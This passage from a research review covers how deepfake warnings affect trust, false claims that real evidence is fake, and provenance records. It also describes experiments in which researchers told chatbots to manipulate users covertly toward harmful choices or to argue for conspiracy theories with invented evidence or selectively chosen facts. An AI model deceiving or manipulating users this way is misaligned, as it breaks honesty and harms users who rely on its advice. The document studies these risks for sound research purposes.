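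Both studies clearly show that the warnings reduced belief in genuine video. The failure to improve detection is weaker evidence, because the first study gave people almost nothing to help them spot a fake. The fake and the real video showed the same stranger making the same promise, and without a warning viewers could not tell them apart. The warning gave no advice on checking a source or comparing a statement with a politician's record. It also appeared right above the clip, so a reader might reasonably have taken it as a hint about that clip. A leaflet that arrived a month before the video would not give that hint. Ternovski and colleagues caution that they tested only one alarmist message, and that other ways of informing people might do less harm.

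In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested a warning that was separate from the news items people judged. In November 2023 they showed some of 897 Canadian adults a two-minute video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake story, with a photograph, about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another group learned how to make a poem and a picture of a car built from potatoes, and a third saw no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in four genuine news items and four AI-generated ones had ever occurred.

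Most people who watched the Putin video wrote that it scared them. Viewers' odds of calling an item fake were 16% higher than in the group without a video, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to 54%. They called both genuine and fake items fake more often, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly differed (d′ was 0.14, against 0.12 without a video). The potato-car group's results fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either.

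However, the evidence for increased doubt is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from an analysis that treated more than 7,000 ratings as independent, although each participant supplied eight, and this makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. When Tulin and colleagues calculated one response bias per person, it shifted towards "fake" as expected, from 0.07 to 0.22, but a difference of that size could have been chance. Participants in every group did barely better than guessing, partly because the team had chosen items that were neither obviously true nor obviously false. The video gave no advice on spotting fakes, so this is another test of alarming people without instructing them.

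### Warnings about misinformation in general

Warnings that don't mention AI have similar effects. Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, measured how 1,305 people rated accurate news headlines after seeing misinformation, a correction, a warning that misinformation is everywhere, or a media-literacy message that put the threat in proportion. The warning could lower the credibility of accurate news, and the media-literacy message was not a reliable solution. PsyPost's *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust* notes that the headlines carried no source and covered only two topics. Participants therefore couldn't rely on a newspaper they knew, the way a reader at home probably would.

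*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest comparison. Its 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong each saw two Facebook posts. Depending on their group, they saw fact-checks, tips for judging news, news coverage of misinformation, or control material. The researchers tested each of the three approaches in a common form and in a form they had designed to do less harm. Participants then rated a mixture of true and false claims. The table shows the statistically significant differences from the control group's ratings, in points on the rating scale.

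| Posts | US: belief in false claims | US: doubt about true claims | Poland: belief in false claims | Poland: doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that stress who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | no clear change |
| Fact-checks that stress the claim itself | −0.37 | no clear change | −0.29 | +0.16 |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
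| Tips for spotting biased news | no clear change | +0.10 | no clear change | +0.16 |
| News about misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 | no clear change | +0.13 |
| The same, with the point that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | +0.13 | no clear change | +0.14 |

The experiment found no clear effects in Hong Kong, perhaps because the sample there was much younger. In the other two countries, most of the posts, including most of the redesigned ones, made people doubt true claims. More than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed what distinguished their version, but the results were similar among those who passed.

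As with the teacher's calls, whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common falsehoods are. If a point of misplaced belief is as bad as a point of misplaced doubt, the American fact-checks that stress who made the claim do more good than harm when at least 23% of the claims people meet are false. For ordinary news about misinformation, the threshold is 47%. Van der Meer and colleagues cite estimates that false information makes up less than 1% of the news people consume, and at that rate both would do more harm than good. The calculation is rough, and a few very dangerous falsehoods could change the answer.

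Hoes and colleagues also measured discernment, the gap between ratings of true and false claims. Only the fact-checks widened this gap, and only in the United States. In Poland, ordinary news about misinformation narrowed it.

Participants also said how much they trusted journalists, scientists, social media and other institutions, and most of the posts did not change their answers. This bears directly on overseers, because people can evidently become more doubtful of individual claims without losing trust in the institutions that normally vouch for them, at least for the few minutes such a survey lasts.

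### Training people to recognise manipulation

Unlike a general warning to be careful, training is supposed to teach people what to look out for. The most studied kind is psychological inoculation, also called prebunking. Participants learn that someone may try to mislead them, see a weakened example of a manipulative technique, such as polarising language or an appeal to fear, and learn why it is misleading. Some versions are short videos and others are online games.

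Early evaluations often could not distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion. In a small deepfake experiment, training raised participants' accuracy by 24 percentage points, but the test contained 25 deepfakes and only four real videos, so anyone who called every video fake would have scored 86%. Large reviews can have a similar problem. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but its two outcomes, perceived credibility and willingness to share, cover only misleading content.

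The dispute over inoculation was about this same point. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes a 2023 reanalysis of the inoculation researchers' data by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, two of the critics of rating gaps in the first section. Using signal detection methods, they concluded that players of inoculation games had become more willing to call any news item false, but no better at telling which ones were.

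Inoculation researchers responded with a larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos both improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without increasing response bias. If that is right, inoculation is an example of calibrated suspicion.

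*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, by another team, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. This network meta-analysis compared several kinds of intervention at once, using data on individual participants. Its main result is that media-literacy training and inoculation made people stricter about believing news but no better at telling true news from false.

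The two analyses conflict less than their summaries suggest. The second has plenty of evidence on media literacy, with 5,015 trained participants in its main analysis, but only 729 on inoculation, or 2,711 in an extended version, according to its supplement. It also reduced ratings on longer scales to "true" or "false". Where a scale had a midpoint, it counted midpoint answers as missing and excluded the people who gave them. In all, it lost about 28% of participants. These exclusions matter because uncertainty is one of the main effects of learning about fakes. Simchon and colleagues therefore have much better data on inoculation.

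Stafford's remaining worry is that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If the group tends to write false items with conspicuous signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot those signs without getting any better at judging ordinary news, and 33 experiments with the same flaw would be little better than one. Hoes and colleagues, whom he cites as independent evidence for the critics, tested fact-checks, tips and news coverage but not inoculation games, so their results can't settle whether the games work. Pfänder and Altay, who have begun their own signal detection meta-analysis, concluded in June 2025 that it was not yet clear whether such interventions make people better judges or merely more sceptical. Their slides predate the reanalysis by Simchon and colleagues.

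A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that both written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot deepfake video and audio of politicians. This result is more encouraging than what Ternovski and colleagues found when they tested warnings alone. The improvement may not last, however, if people learn to look for visual flaws that the next generation of software removes. Advice to find out who published a clip should stay useful for longer.

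Some simple tips for spotting fake news seem to do little harm. In the experiments by Hoes and colleagues, such tips were the only posts that did not clearly increase doubt about true claims in either the United States or Poland, and they reduced false beliefs a little in the United States. However, Tulin and colleagues describe earlier work in which tips lowered the credibility of both fake and genuine news, though genuine news lost less. This resembles the mixed outcome in the first section, where the teacher became a better judge but believed honest callers less often. For media literacy, the network meta-analysis suggests that such mixed results are more typical.

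### Helping people accept true news

If people already lean towards doubt, it may be more useful to teach them what reliable news looks like. Tulin and colleagues describe a growing body of work on such interventions. Some reassure readers that most news stories are reliable, particularly those with informative, credible headlines. Others try to make the news itself more trustworthy, for example by reducing bias and reporting in more depth.

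Attempts to reassure people have had mixed results. Van der Meer and colleagues cite one experiment in which balanced warnings, which mentioned disinformation but added that people can overestimate it, made the threat seem smaller. They cite another in which participants saw statistics on how little misinformation others consume and came to think the problem was bigger. In the table above, the posts explaining that misinformation is not widespread increased doubt about true claims in the United States and Poland about as much as the alarming version did. Hoes and colleagues suspect that their message was too vague because it gave no figure for how rare misinformation is, but the earlier experiment with statistics makes that explanation less convincing. Perhaps any message about misinformation, even a reassuring one, mostly reminds people that it exists.

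This suggests leaving misinformation out of the message and giving people direct reasons to believe a good source. Van der Meer and colleagues mention that boxes explaining how journalists produced a story can make it more credible. An overseer could similarly publish how it tested an AI model along with its warning. Researchers would still have to test such measures on false items, because a dishonest publisher can add an explanatory box too.

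Feedback on both true and false items could guard against too much doubt as well as too much belief. People who learn after answering that they have rejected a true story have a reason to become less sceptical, which a warning never gives them. So far there is little evidence that feedback works. The network meta-analysis found no significant effect of feedback alone, but only 57 people had received it, so the analysis could easily have missed a useful effect. Another 1,466 people received feedback together with inoculation, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

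The evidence for payment is stronger. When researchers offered 1,246 participants money, the participants became better at telling true news from false, and their cut-off did not move. Presumably they took more care because a mistake in either direction could lose them money. Paying the public to read the news carefully is impractical, but the finding suggests that some people could already judge news better than they usually do, and that a lack of effort explains part of their errors.

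### What one sitting can't show

Nearly all these experiments measured trust within minutes of a warning. When Hoes and colleagues went back to their American participants a week later, every effect had disappeared, including the reduction in false beliefs. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a single warning does lasting harm or lasting good. The network meta-analysis is less reassuring about training. In its extended analysis, people were better at telling true from false after three to four weeks, but they were also stricter about what they believed.

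People outside experiments see many warnings, and Ternovski and colleagues point out that repeated news coverage could amount to a much larger dose than their single paragraph. Researchers can't measure the effect of that coverage with a control group, because its members have been reading it for years too. If a decade of headlines about fake news had made everyone more suspicious, both groups would start out equally suspicious, and comparing them would show only the effect of one more warning. Tulin and colleagues suggest that past warnings explain why even people who saw no video in their study leaned towards answering "fake", but that lean was too small to distinguish from zero, so it only weakly supports the idea.

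The earlier cautions about artificial tests apply here too, since researchers ask participants to judge every item and rarely let them check anything. However, researchers who varied the proportion of fakes in experiments with political speeches found that it had little influence on how well participants told real speeches from fake ones. A test full of fakes might still make people more suspicious overall.

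News is also an imperfect stand-in for honest warnings. A participant who wrongly rejects a headline about an election loses nothing and doesn't have to act, whereas someone warned that an AI system is unsafe may have to give up a system she finds useful because an organization she has barely heard of says so. None of these experiments measured whether people who had just learned about deepfakes would act on such a warning if they had been able to confirm who sent it.

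To study lasting distrust, Tulin and colleagues propose that people donate their social media data, so that researchers can reconstruct how many warnings each person has seen. Researchers could then compare that history with how much genuine news each person now rejects. This would cover years instead of minutes, but it would not prove that the warnings caused the distrust. People who are already suspicious may pay more attention to warnings, and platforms may then show them more warnings.

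## False claims that genuine evidence is fake

A general warning about deepfakes can make people doubt a real recording, as happened in the experiment with the Mitt Romney clip. A person gains a liar's dividend if falsely calling damaging evidence fake leaves him better off than another response would have, such as keeping quiet, apologising or simply saying the event never happened. The choice of alternative matters a great deal, and the two main research teams compared the lie with different ones.

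### Denying a written report and denying a video

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on false denials, five surveys of 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the surveys, participants then saw either no reply from the politician or a denial written by the researchers, in which the politician claimed that the story was false and misleading or, if the participant had watched a video, that it was a deepfake.

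The false claim came in two versions. One spread uncertainty, as Syrian president Bashar al-Assad did when he dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". The other rallied supporters by blaming political opponents for the story. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

When the scandal was presented in a written report, both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician compared with silence. Averaged across the surveys, the uncertainty version raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and the rallying version by 0.21. In the first survey, 44% of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim. That is a large effect for one short statement, though the statement came straight after the scandal and nobody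 contradicted it.

The researchers expected the rallying version to work mainly on the politician's own party. Support rose by 0.28 there, but it also rose by 0.17 among people from the opposing party. These results only partly support Chesney and Citron's prediction that people would use the new doubt selectively.

The false claims mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues tested each version twice, and in three of the four tests the politician gained no detectable support. The exception was the rallying version in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14. This result is only weak evidence that the dividend grows as people learn about deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% in the first survey to 8%, but the later survey also took place just after an election and used a different pool of participants. Greater awareness should also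 have helped the uncertainty version, which still had no detectable effect.

Two features of the design may have made video look more robust than it is. Denying a written story meant claiming only that it was untrue, while denying a video meant implying that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim. Participants were also somewhat familiar with half of the videos, and people tend to believe what they have come across before.

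If viewers trust video this much, a politician who truthfully calls a video a deepfake may also fail to persuade anyone, as Schiff and colleagues point out. The same could happen to an FBI official whose face appears in a scam video.

### How a denial raises support

The evidence is mixed on whether these false claims work by making people disbelieve the story. In most of the surveys, the claims had no clear effect on belief. The researchers suspected that their question was ambiguous, since "the story" could mean the scandal or the politician's account of it. In the last survey, they instead asked whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Of the people who saw no reply, 44% thought so, compared with 36% of those who saw the uncertainty version and 35% of those who saw the rallying version.

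Most of the people who stopped believing the story moved to the middle of the scale rather than to disbelief. The share choosing the middle rose from 31% to 36% after the uncertainty version and to 38% after the rallying version, while outright disbelief rose by only two or three points. That shift may be enough to help a politician in trouble. Other people may have believed the report and liked the politician better for fighting back.

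### An apology as the comparison

Grohmann, Halle and Appel found a much more worrying result for video in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring through a speech. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement from the politician, who either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

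People rated the politicians as much better leaders when they lied that the video was a deepfake than when they apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01. The lie also made people doubt the video more. On another seven-point scale, where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant technically manipulated, ratings of the first clip rose from 4.09 to 5.21 and ratings of the second from 3.32 to 4.12. Viewers of the first clip moved from undecided towards "manipulated", and viewers of the second moved from leaning towards "genuine" to undecided.

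However, a politician who apologises for being drunk at work removes any doubt that it happened, and people will probably think less of his leadership than if he had kept quiet. Suppose he would have scored 4.2 on the scale if he had said nothing. Lying would then have gained him almost nothing, and nearly the whole gap between lying and apologising would be due to the harm done by the apology. Nobody knows the real figure because, as Grohmann and colleagues acknowledge, they had no group that saw the video without a reply.

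Their analysis suggests that doubt about the video explains only a small part of the gap. They could attribute about 0.20 of the 1.22 points separating the two groups to viewers thinking the clip was manipulated. Even that estimate is uncertain, because they did not randomly assign which viewers would think the clip was manipulated.

The table sets out what each comparison has found. The figures are differences in standard deviations between a claim of fakery and the alternative.

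| Alternative | Written report | Genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | +0.17 to +0.21 in support | No clear gain in three of four tests; +0.14 in the other |
| Apology | +0.10 in support | About +1 in leadership ratings |
| Plain denial | +0.06 in support, which could be chance | Not tested |

The two teams' results on video are compatible, because a politician filmed doing something embarrassing may gain little by calling the video a deepfake rather than staying silent, and still do far better than one who apologizes. Comparing the lie with silence shows whether it repairs any damage, and comparing it with an apology shows whether honesty hurts a politician more than lying does.

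The last row is the most informative for the theory of the liar's dividend. People denied things long before deepfakes existed, so the question is whether a denial works better when it mentions how common fakes are than when it only says "I never said that". Schiff and colleagues tested this in a survey of 2,996 people using written reports, and the difference was too small to separate from chance. They note that plain denials may also work better now that people expect fakes, so the result does not rule out the theory. Neither team ran the more direct test of teaching only some participants about deepfakes first.

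### Trust in the media

Both teams also asked about trust in the media, where spillover would appear. Schiff and colleagues compared false claims with silence in four surveys, and the claims did not clearly lower media trust in any of them. For the uncertainty version, the precision-weighted average of the four estimates is a drop of 0.03 standard deviations, and a drop of more than about 0.08 is unlikely. This is fairly strong evidence that one false denial does little general damage to media trust.

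Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the false claim than after an apology. The most likely reason is that an apology raises trust, because the politician confirms that the journalists were right. Grohmann and colleagues found no such difference, but their sample was too small to reliably detect effects below about 0.42. They did find that people who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less. Which causes which is unclear, since people who already distrust the media may be quicker to call a video fake.

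Trust in the media also had limited room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of the Americans who saw no reply said they trusted the media. The exposure was small too. It was one statement from one retired politician, and nobody has tested the effect of fifty such statements.

### Denials in court

Lawyers have tried versions of the same argument. Guy Reffitt, who joined the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, was the first of the rioters to face a jury. His lawyer suggested that video evidence against him might be deepfaked. Prosecutors also presented testimony from Reffitt's son and from a man who had travelled to Washington with him, and in March 2022 the jury convicted Reffitt on all five counts.

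Tesla's lawyers made a subtler argument in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in 2018 while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. The family wanted to question Elon Musk about a 2016 recording in which he said that Tesla cars could already drive more safely than a person. The lawyers replied that they could not vouch for the recording, because Musk could not remember the details and was the subject of many deepfakes, but they did not claim it was fake. In 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called this position deeply troubling, because it would let any famous person disown his public statements, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. The case settled the following year.

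Tesla's argument is close to the uncertainty version in the experiments, since it casts doubt on a recording without making a claim that an expert could disprove. It failed because a judge could order Musk to testify under oath about whether he had said the words. American courts also require whoever presents a recording to offer some evidence that it is authentic, which the other side can challenge. A journalist who publishes a leaked recording cannot make its subject answer questions.

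Even so, two failed arguments don't show that such arguments usually fail. A denial that led prosecutors to drop a video as evidence, or a family to settle early, would probably never make the news.

### Denials in politics

Politicians were calling real evidence fake before deepfakes were convincing. In 2017, according to Schiff and colleagues, Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. The same year, Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called tapes of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them. Fouts won another term in 2019. Voters may have believed him, or they may have believed the tapes and voted for him anyway.

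People other than the subject of a recording can also call it fake. When Gabon's government released a video showing that its president was healthy, a claim that it was a deepfake benefited his opponents and helped set off an unsuccessful military coup.

When asked in September 2025 about a video of a bag dropping from a White House window, Donald Trump said it was probably AI-generated, although his press office had already told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI, which made the incentive for false denials explicit. Trump may have been guessing about the bag rather than lying, but a false denial can make listeners distrust a genuine recording either way.

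AI systems themselves now wrongly call genuine evidence fake. Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* reports that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, labelled a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a London protest as fake, in a case that drew two million views. Grok also judged a deepfake image of the Bondi Beach shooting to be real. Its mistake about the police video gave people a reason to doubt a body whose evidence they would normally accept, even though nobody had lied.

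### The French riots of October 2026

On October 17, 2026, protests over living costs in Paris and other French cities turned into rioting and looting. Trump blamed Muslim migrants without evidence. Four days later, in Qatar, French President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of exploiting the unrest. "We've seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France," he said, according to the Associated Press report *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (ABC News, 2026). He did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

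Fabricated images did circulate. Enikos' *Γαλλία* (2026), a Greek news report, lists a demonstrator dressed as the Pink Panther, a half-naked elderly couple and Palestinian flags under the Eiffel Tower. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026) reports that one post about the couple, supposedly victims of an attack, had passed 3 million views by October 19, when the Paris prosecutor's office said it had no information to support the allegation. Some misleading footage involved no AI. Lee and Summers' *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, a fact-check for the Australian Associated Press, found old and unrelated clips among the AI-generated ones.

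Plenty of dramatic footage was genuine too. The newsletter article *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) cites Reuters and Le Monde reports of clashes, fires and livestreamed looting. Millions watched videos of protesters throwing stones at police vehicles.

Macron's statement was therefore true but incomplete. There is no evidence that he called any genuine recording fake or denied that the riots had happened, so it would be wrong to count this as a case of the liar's dividend. But someone who had seen both the Pink Panther and the stone-throwing could not tell from his words which one to doubt. An honest but vague warning about fakes can do some of the same damage as a false denial. Popular AI suggests that officials who call footage fake should name the clip, explain how others can check it and correct themselves if they are wrong. An overseer who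 warns the public about deepfakes could do the same.

### How common false denials are

These cases cannot show how often people falsely call evidence fake. They became known because the speaker was famous, the lie was brazen or the recording was easy to authenticate. If someone successfully denied an obscure recording, there would be no record that the denial was false.

A useful rate would cover all denials, true and false, because a listener who hears "that's AI" needs to know how often such claims are right. Suppose that 1,000 damaging clips of politicians appear, of which 100 are fake. Everyone shown in a fake clip calls it fake, and so do a tenth of those shown in genuine clips. That makes 100 true denials and 90 false ones, so a listener who believes a denial will be right 53% of the time. If only 20 of the clips were fake, the figure would drop to 17%, because fewer deepfake victims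 would be making the honest denials that lend liars credibility.

False denials can also become less effective as more politicians make them. If half of the politicians in the genuine clips called them fake, there would be 450 false denials and 100 true ones, so only 18% of denials would be true. Listeners who kept track would learn to ignore denials. Whether people do keep track is an open question, which Grohmann and colleagues suggest studying by repeating the claims.

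Existing collections mostly count fakes. AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Because fact-checkers choose what to examine, this figure does not measure how much of what people see is AI-generated false content. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* analyses 112 examples of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026, which the charity does not present as an exhaustive sample. A politician's false claim that a real video is fake would not normally be included, because AI did not generate or alter the video.

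The report classifies 94 of the 112 items as substantively false or misleading, and concludes that these items gave the public more reason to distrust information. That may be true, but it is a judgement about the content and does not measure whether anyone's trust changed.

A larger dataset might help researchers estimate how often people falsely claim that genuine evidence is fake. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 91,452 misleading posts, both AI-generated and not, that X users had flagged through Community Notes. The posts that were not AI-generated could include some that wrongly called a genuine video AI-generated. Researchers could search the notes for such posts and compare their number with the number of AI fakes. The result would be better than a list of anecdotes, though it would cover only posts that users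 noticed on one platform.

The evidence so far indicates that false denials happen and that AI fakes are common enough to make such denials plausible. It does not show whether false denials or AI fakes are more common.

Surveys suggest that the public would find it hard to check a denial by watching the video. The Independent's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’* (2026) reports that only 3% of people in Britain find it very easy to tell whether an online video is genuine. This too measures the opportunity for false denials rather than their success, since people who are unsure about videos in general may still disbelieve a politician with an obvious motive to lie.

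### Provenance records

A provenance record is a tamper-evident history attached to a photo or video. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it computes a hash, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash, along with details such as the time and the device. Editing software can add a signed entry for each change. Anyone can check the signatures against public certificates and see whether the file still matches its record.

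Signed recordings make a false denial harder to sustain. A politician faced with one can no longer just say that anyone can fake a video. He has to claim that someone stole a signing key, tricked the camera or staged the scene, and experts can investigate each of those claims. A signed date would also have exposed the old footage that people passed off as the French riots.

Some of those attacks work. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not taken. Someone can also use a signing camera to film a deepfake playing on a good screen. Even a genuine record does not show that a clip is representative or that its caption is honest.

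A more common problem is that the record is missing. Most phones and cameras do not create one, many platforms strip it from uploaded files, and a screen recording does not copy it. A witness may also remove it on purpose, since the device and time it lists could identify, for example, an employee who leaked a recording.

Witnesses whose recordings lack provenance records could be worse off than they are today if such records become normal. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 clips are genuine and none has a record, so any given clip has a 90% chance of being real. If 80% of the genuine clips then get a valid record and no fakes do, viewers can fully trust those 720 clips. The other 280 clips consist of 180 genuine ones and 100 fakes, so a clip without a record now has only a 64% chance of being real. A whistleblower with such a clip would lose some credibility, even as established newsrooms and regulators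 gained it.

Labels on synthetic media can show that a video is synthetic, but they do little for someone who needs to defend a real recording. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of certain generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, with extra time for some existing systems. A video without a mark may still be synthetic, because forgers can use tools that don't add one.

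### Fast independent checks

Someone has to check recordings that lack a provenance record. In one of their surveys, Schiff and colleagues followed the politician's false claim with a fact-check that rejected it. The claim alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, but the gain was negligible when the fact-check followed. This finding is encouraging but weak, because the original gain was only borderline significant and left little for the fact-check to remove. Everyone in that group also saw the fact-check immediately, whereas outside an experiment many people who hear such a claim never see it corrected.

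Fact-checking of the French fakes was slow. The prosecutor's office answered questions about the elderly couple two days after the riots, by which time millions had seen the post, and the Australian fact-check appeared after ten days. Someone defending a genuine clip faces the same delay and may also lack the material needed to check it. Hundreds of people can film a riot from different angles, and journalists can compare their footage. If an employee records a meeting between four people, there may be no other footage and no willing witness.

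Many people now ask chatbots whether a picture is real, and they get an answer within seconds. In the first five months of a trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors. Most of the models it asked identified an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, so their reliable answers came only after people had checked the claims.

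## Experiments in which a chatbot deceives people

The chatbots in Full Fact's trial mistakenly judged a fake picture to be real. In other experiments, researchers have instructed chatbots to mislead people on purpose. Everyone misled in these experiments learned about it before leaving, so they were in much the same position as a user who discovers that an AI system has been lying to her.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

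Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*) recruited 488 Americans to ask a chatbot for advice. Participants first rated how true they found eight statements, from 0 to 100, and then picked a topic on which their belief was low and unsure. Each exchanged seven to ten messages with the chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers had told it to steer the person towards something harmful without admitting it had an agenda. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might push high-risk decisions.

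About half the participants also had DISARM, an interface that exposed the chatbot's manipulative tactics. After the third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a tactic such as flattery. Participants could click the tag to see the manipulative words highlighted, with a note on the hidden aim they might serve.

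People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a difference of half a standard deviation. People who saw the disclosures also rated the chatbot's good intentions lower, at 3.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.02 among those who did not. The disclosures lowered ratings of its ethics (from 4.59 to 2.81) more than ratings of its ability (from 5.09 to 4.09), as one would expect after an integrity violation. The people the chatbot had influenced most still thought fairly well of it.

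The researchers then told both groups that they had instructed the chatbot to manipulate them, and for what purpose. Afterwards they repeated four questions from the start of the experiment about AI assistants in general.

| Agreement about AI assistants in general (1–7) | No disclosures: before | No disclosures: after | Disclosures: before | Disclosures: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 | 5.04 | 5.22 | 4.84 |
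| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.61 | 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 | 4.52 | 4.83 | 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without checking it | 3.29 | 2.99 | 3.47 | 3.07 |

Seven of the eight falls in ratings are statistically clear. The exception is the belief that assistants act in users' best interests, among people who had seen no disclosures. Distrust therefore spilled over to other companies' assistants, which had deceived nobody, but the effect is modest. The largest falls, on honesty, are about half a point, and both groups' ratings stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Some of the change may be an improvement, since people are safer when they check an assistant's advice.

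Warning people during the conversation lowered their ratings of AI in general little more than telling them afterwards did. Only the rating of whether AI acts in users' best interests fell reliably further in the group warned during the conversation, but that group had kept most of its original beliefs.

The experiment can't show whether this distrust was calibrated, because no participant used an honest chatbot. The tags were also unusually reliable, since they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which a real warning system could not see. Smith and colleagues had another AI model identify the tactics from the text alone. Its labels scored between 0.01 and 0.11 for agreement with those of two human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. A warning system that poor would flag many honest replies,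 and people might learn to distrust those replies too.

Participants answered the last questions within minutes of the reveal, so nobody knows how they felt a month later. The researchers didn't ask about AI in general between the conversation and the reveal, so they can't tell how much of the fall each one caused. They asked about trust in other people only at the start, and never asked about regulators, outside evaluators or safety teams. Participants also had little at stake compared with victims of romance-scam chatbots, who can lose their savings.

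### A chatbot that argues for conspiracy theories

Trust can go up when nobody points out the deception. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. Almost all of the theories were false. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it.

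The researchers also asked people whether they generally trusted AI technologies like ChatGPT. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.52 points among people who had heard the case for the conspiracy and by 0.37 among those who had heard the case against. Compared with the second group, the first group thought the chatbot made stronger arguments and told them more they didn't know, but they didn't find it more biased. One likely reason is that it was agreeing with something they already half believed. The consent form had warned everyone that information in the study might be inaccurate, but this evidently did not make them wary.

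The difference between the two groups is tiny, at 0.09 standard deviations, and the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance. In the second experiment, with ordinary GPT-4o, the difference was the same size but could have been due to chance. The paper's pooled result for all four experiments is in the opposite direction, with trust 0.09 standard deviations higher after the chatbot argued against the conspiracy. The reversed sign may be an error, or the newer models in the fourth experiment may have changed the pattern. The safer conclusion is that a chatbot could lie freely without losing people's trust, rather than that lying makes people trust AI more.

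Comparing this study with DISARM suggests that deception lowers trust only when people notice it or someone reveals it. The comparison is loose, because the topics, chatbots and questions all differed. DISARM provides better evidence because it randomised who saw the disclosures, and people who didn't see them rated the same manipulative chatbot's intentions 1.5 points higher than those who did. In interviews before the main experiment, participants also recognised the manipulation themselves because an early version of the chatbot pushed so hard, and Smith and colleagues then made it subtler.

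If that is right, users' trust is a poor guide to a chatbot's honesty. People who reveal a deception would also be in an awkward position, because trust would fall after their announcement rather than after the lie.

Some deceptions contain little that can be exposed as false. In the third conspiracy experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, and its case for the theory still raised belief by 4.6 points. It did this partly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a fact-checker who checked every line of such a conversation might find nothing false.

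### What happened after the correction

After a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues showed participants a notice saying that the AI might have used fabricated information. Participants then talked to a second chatbot, which rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first chatbot conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below that level.

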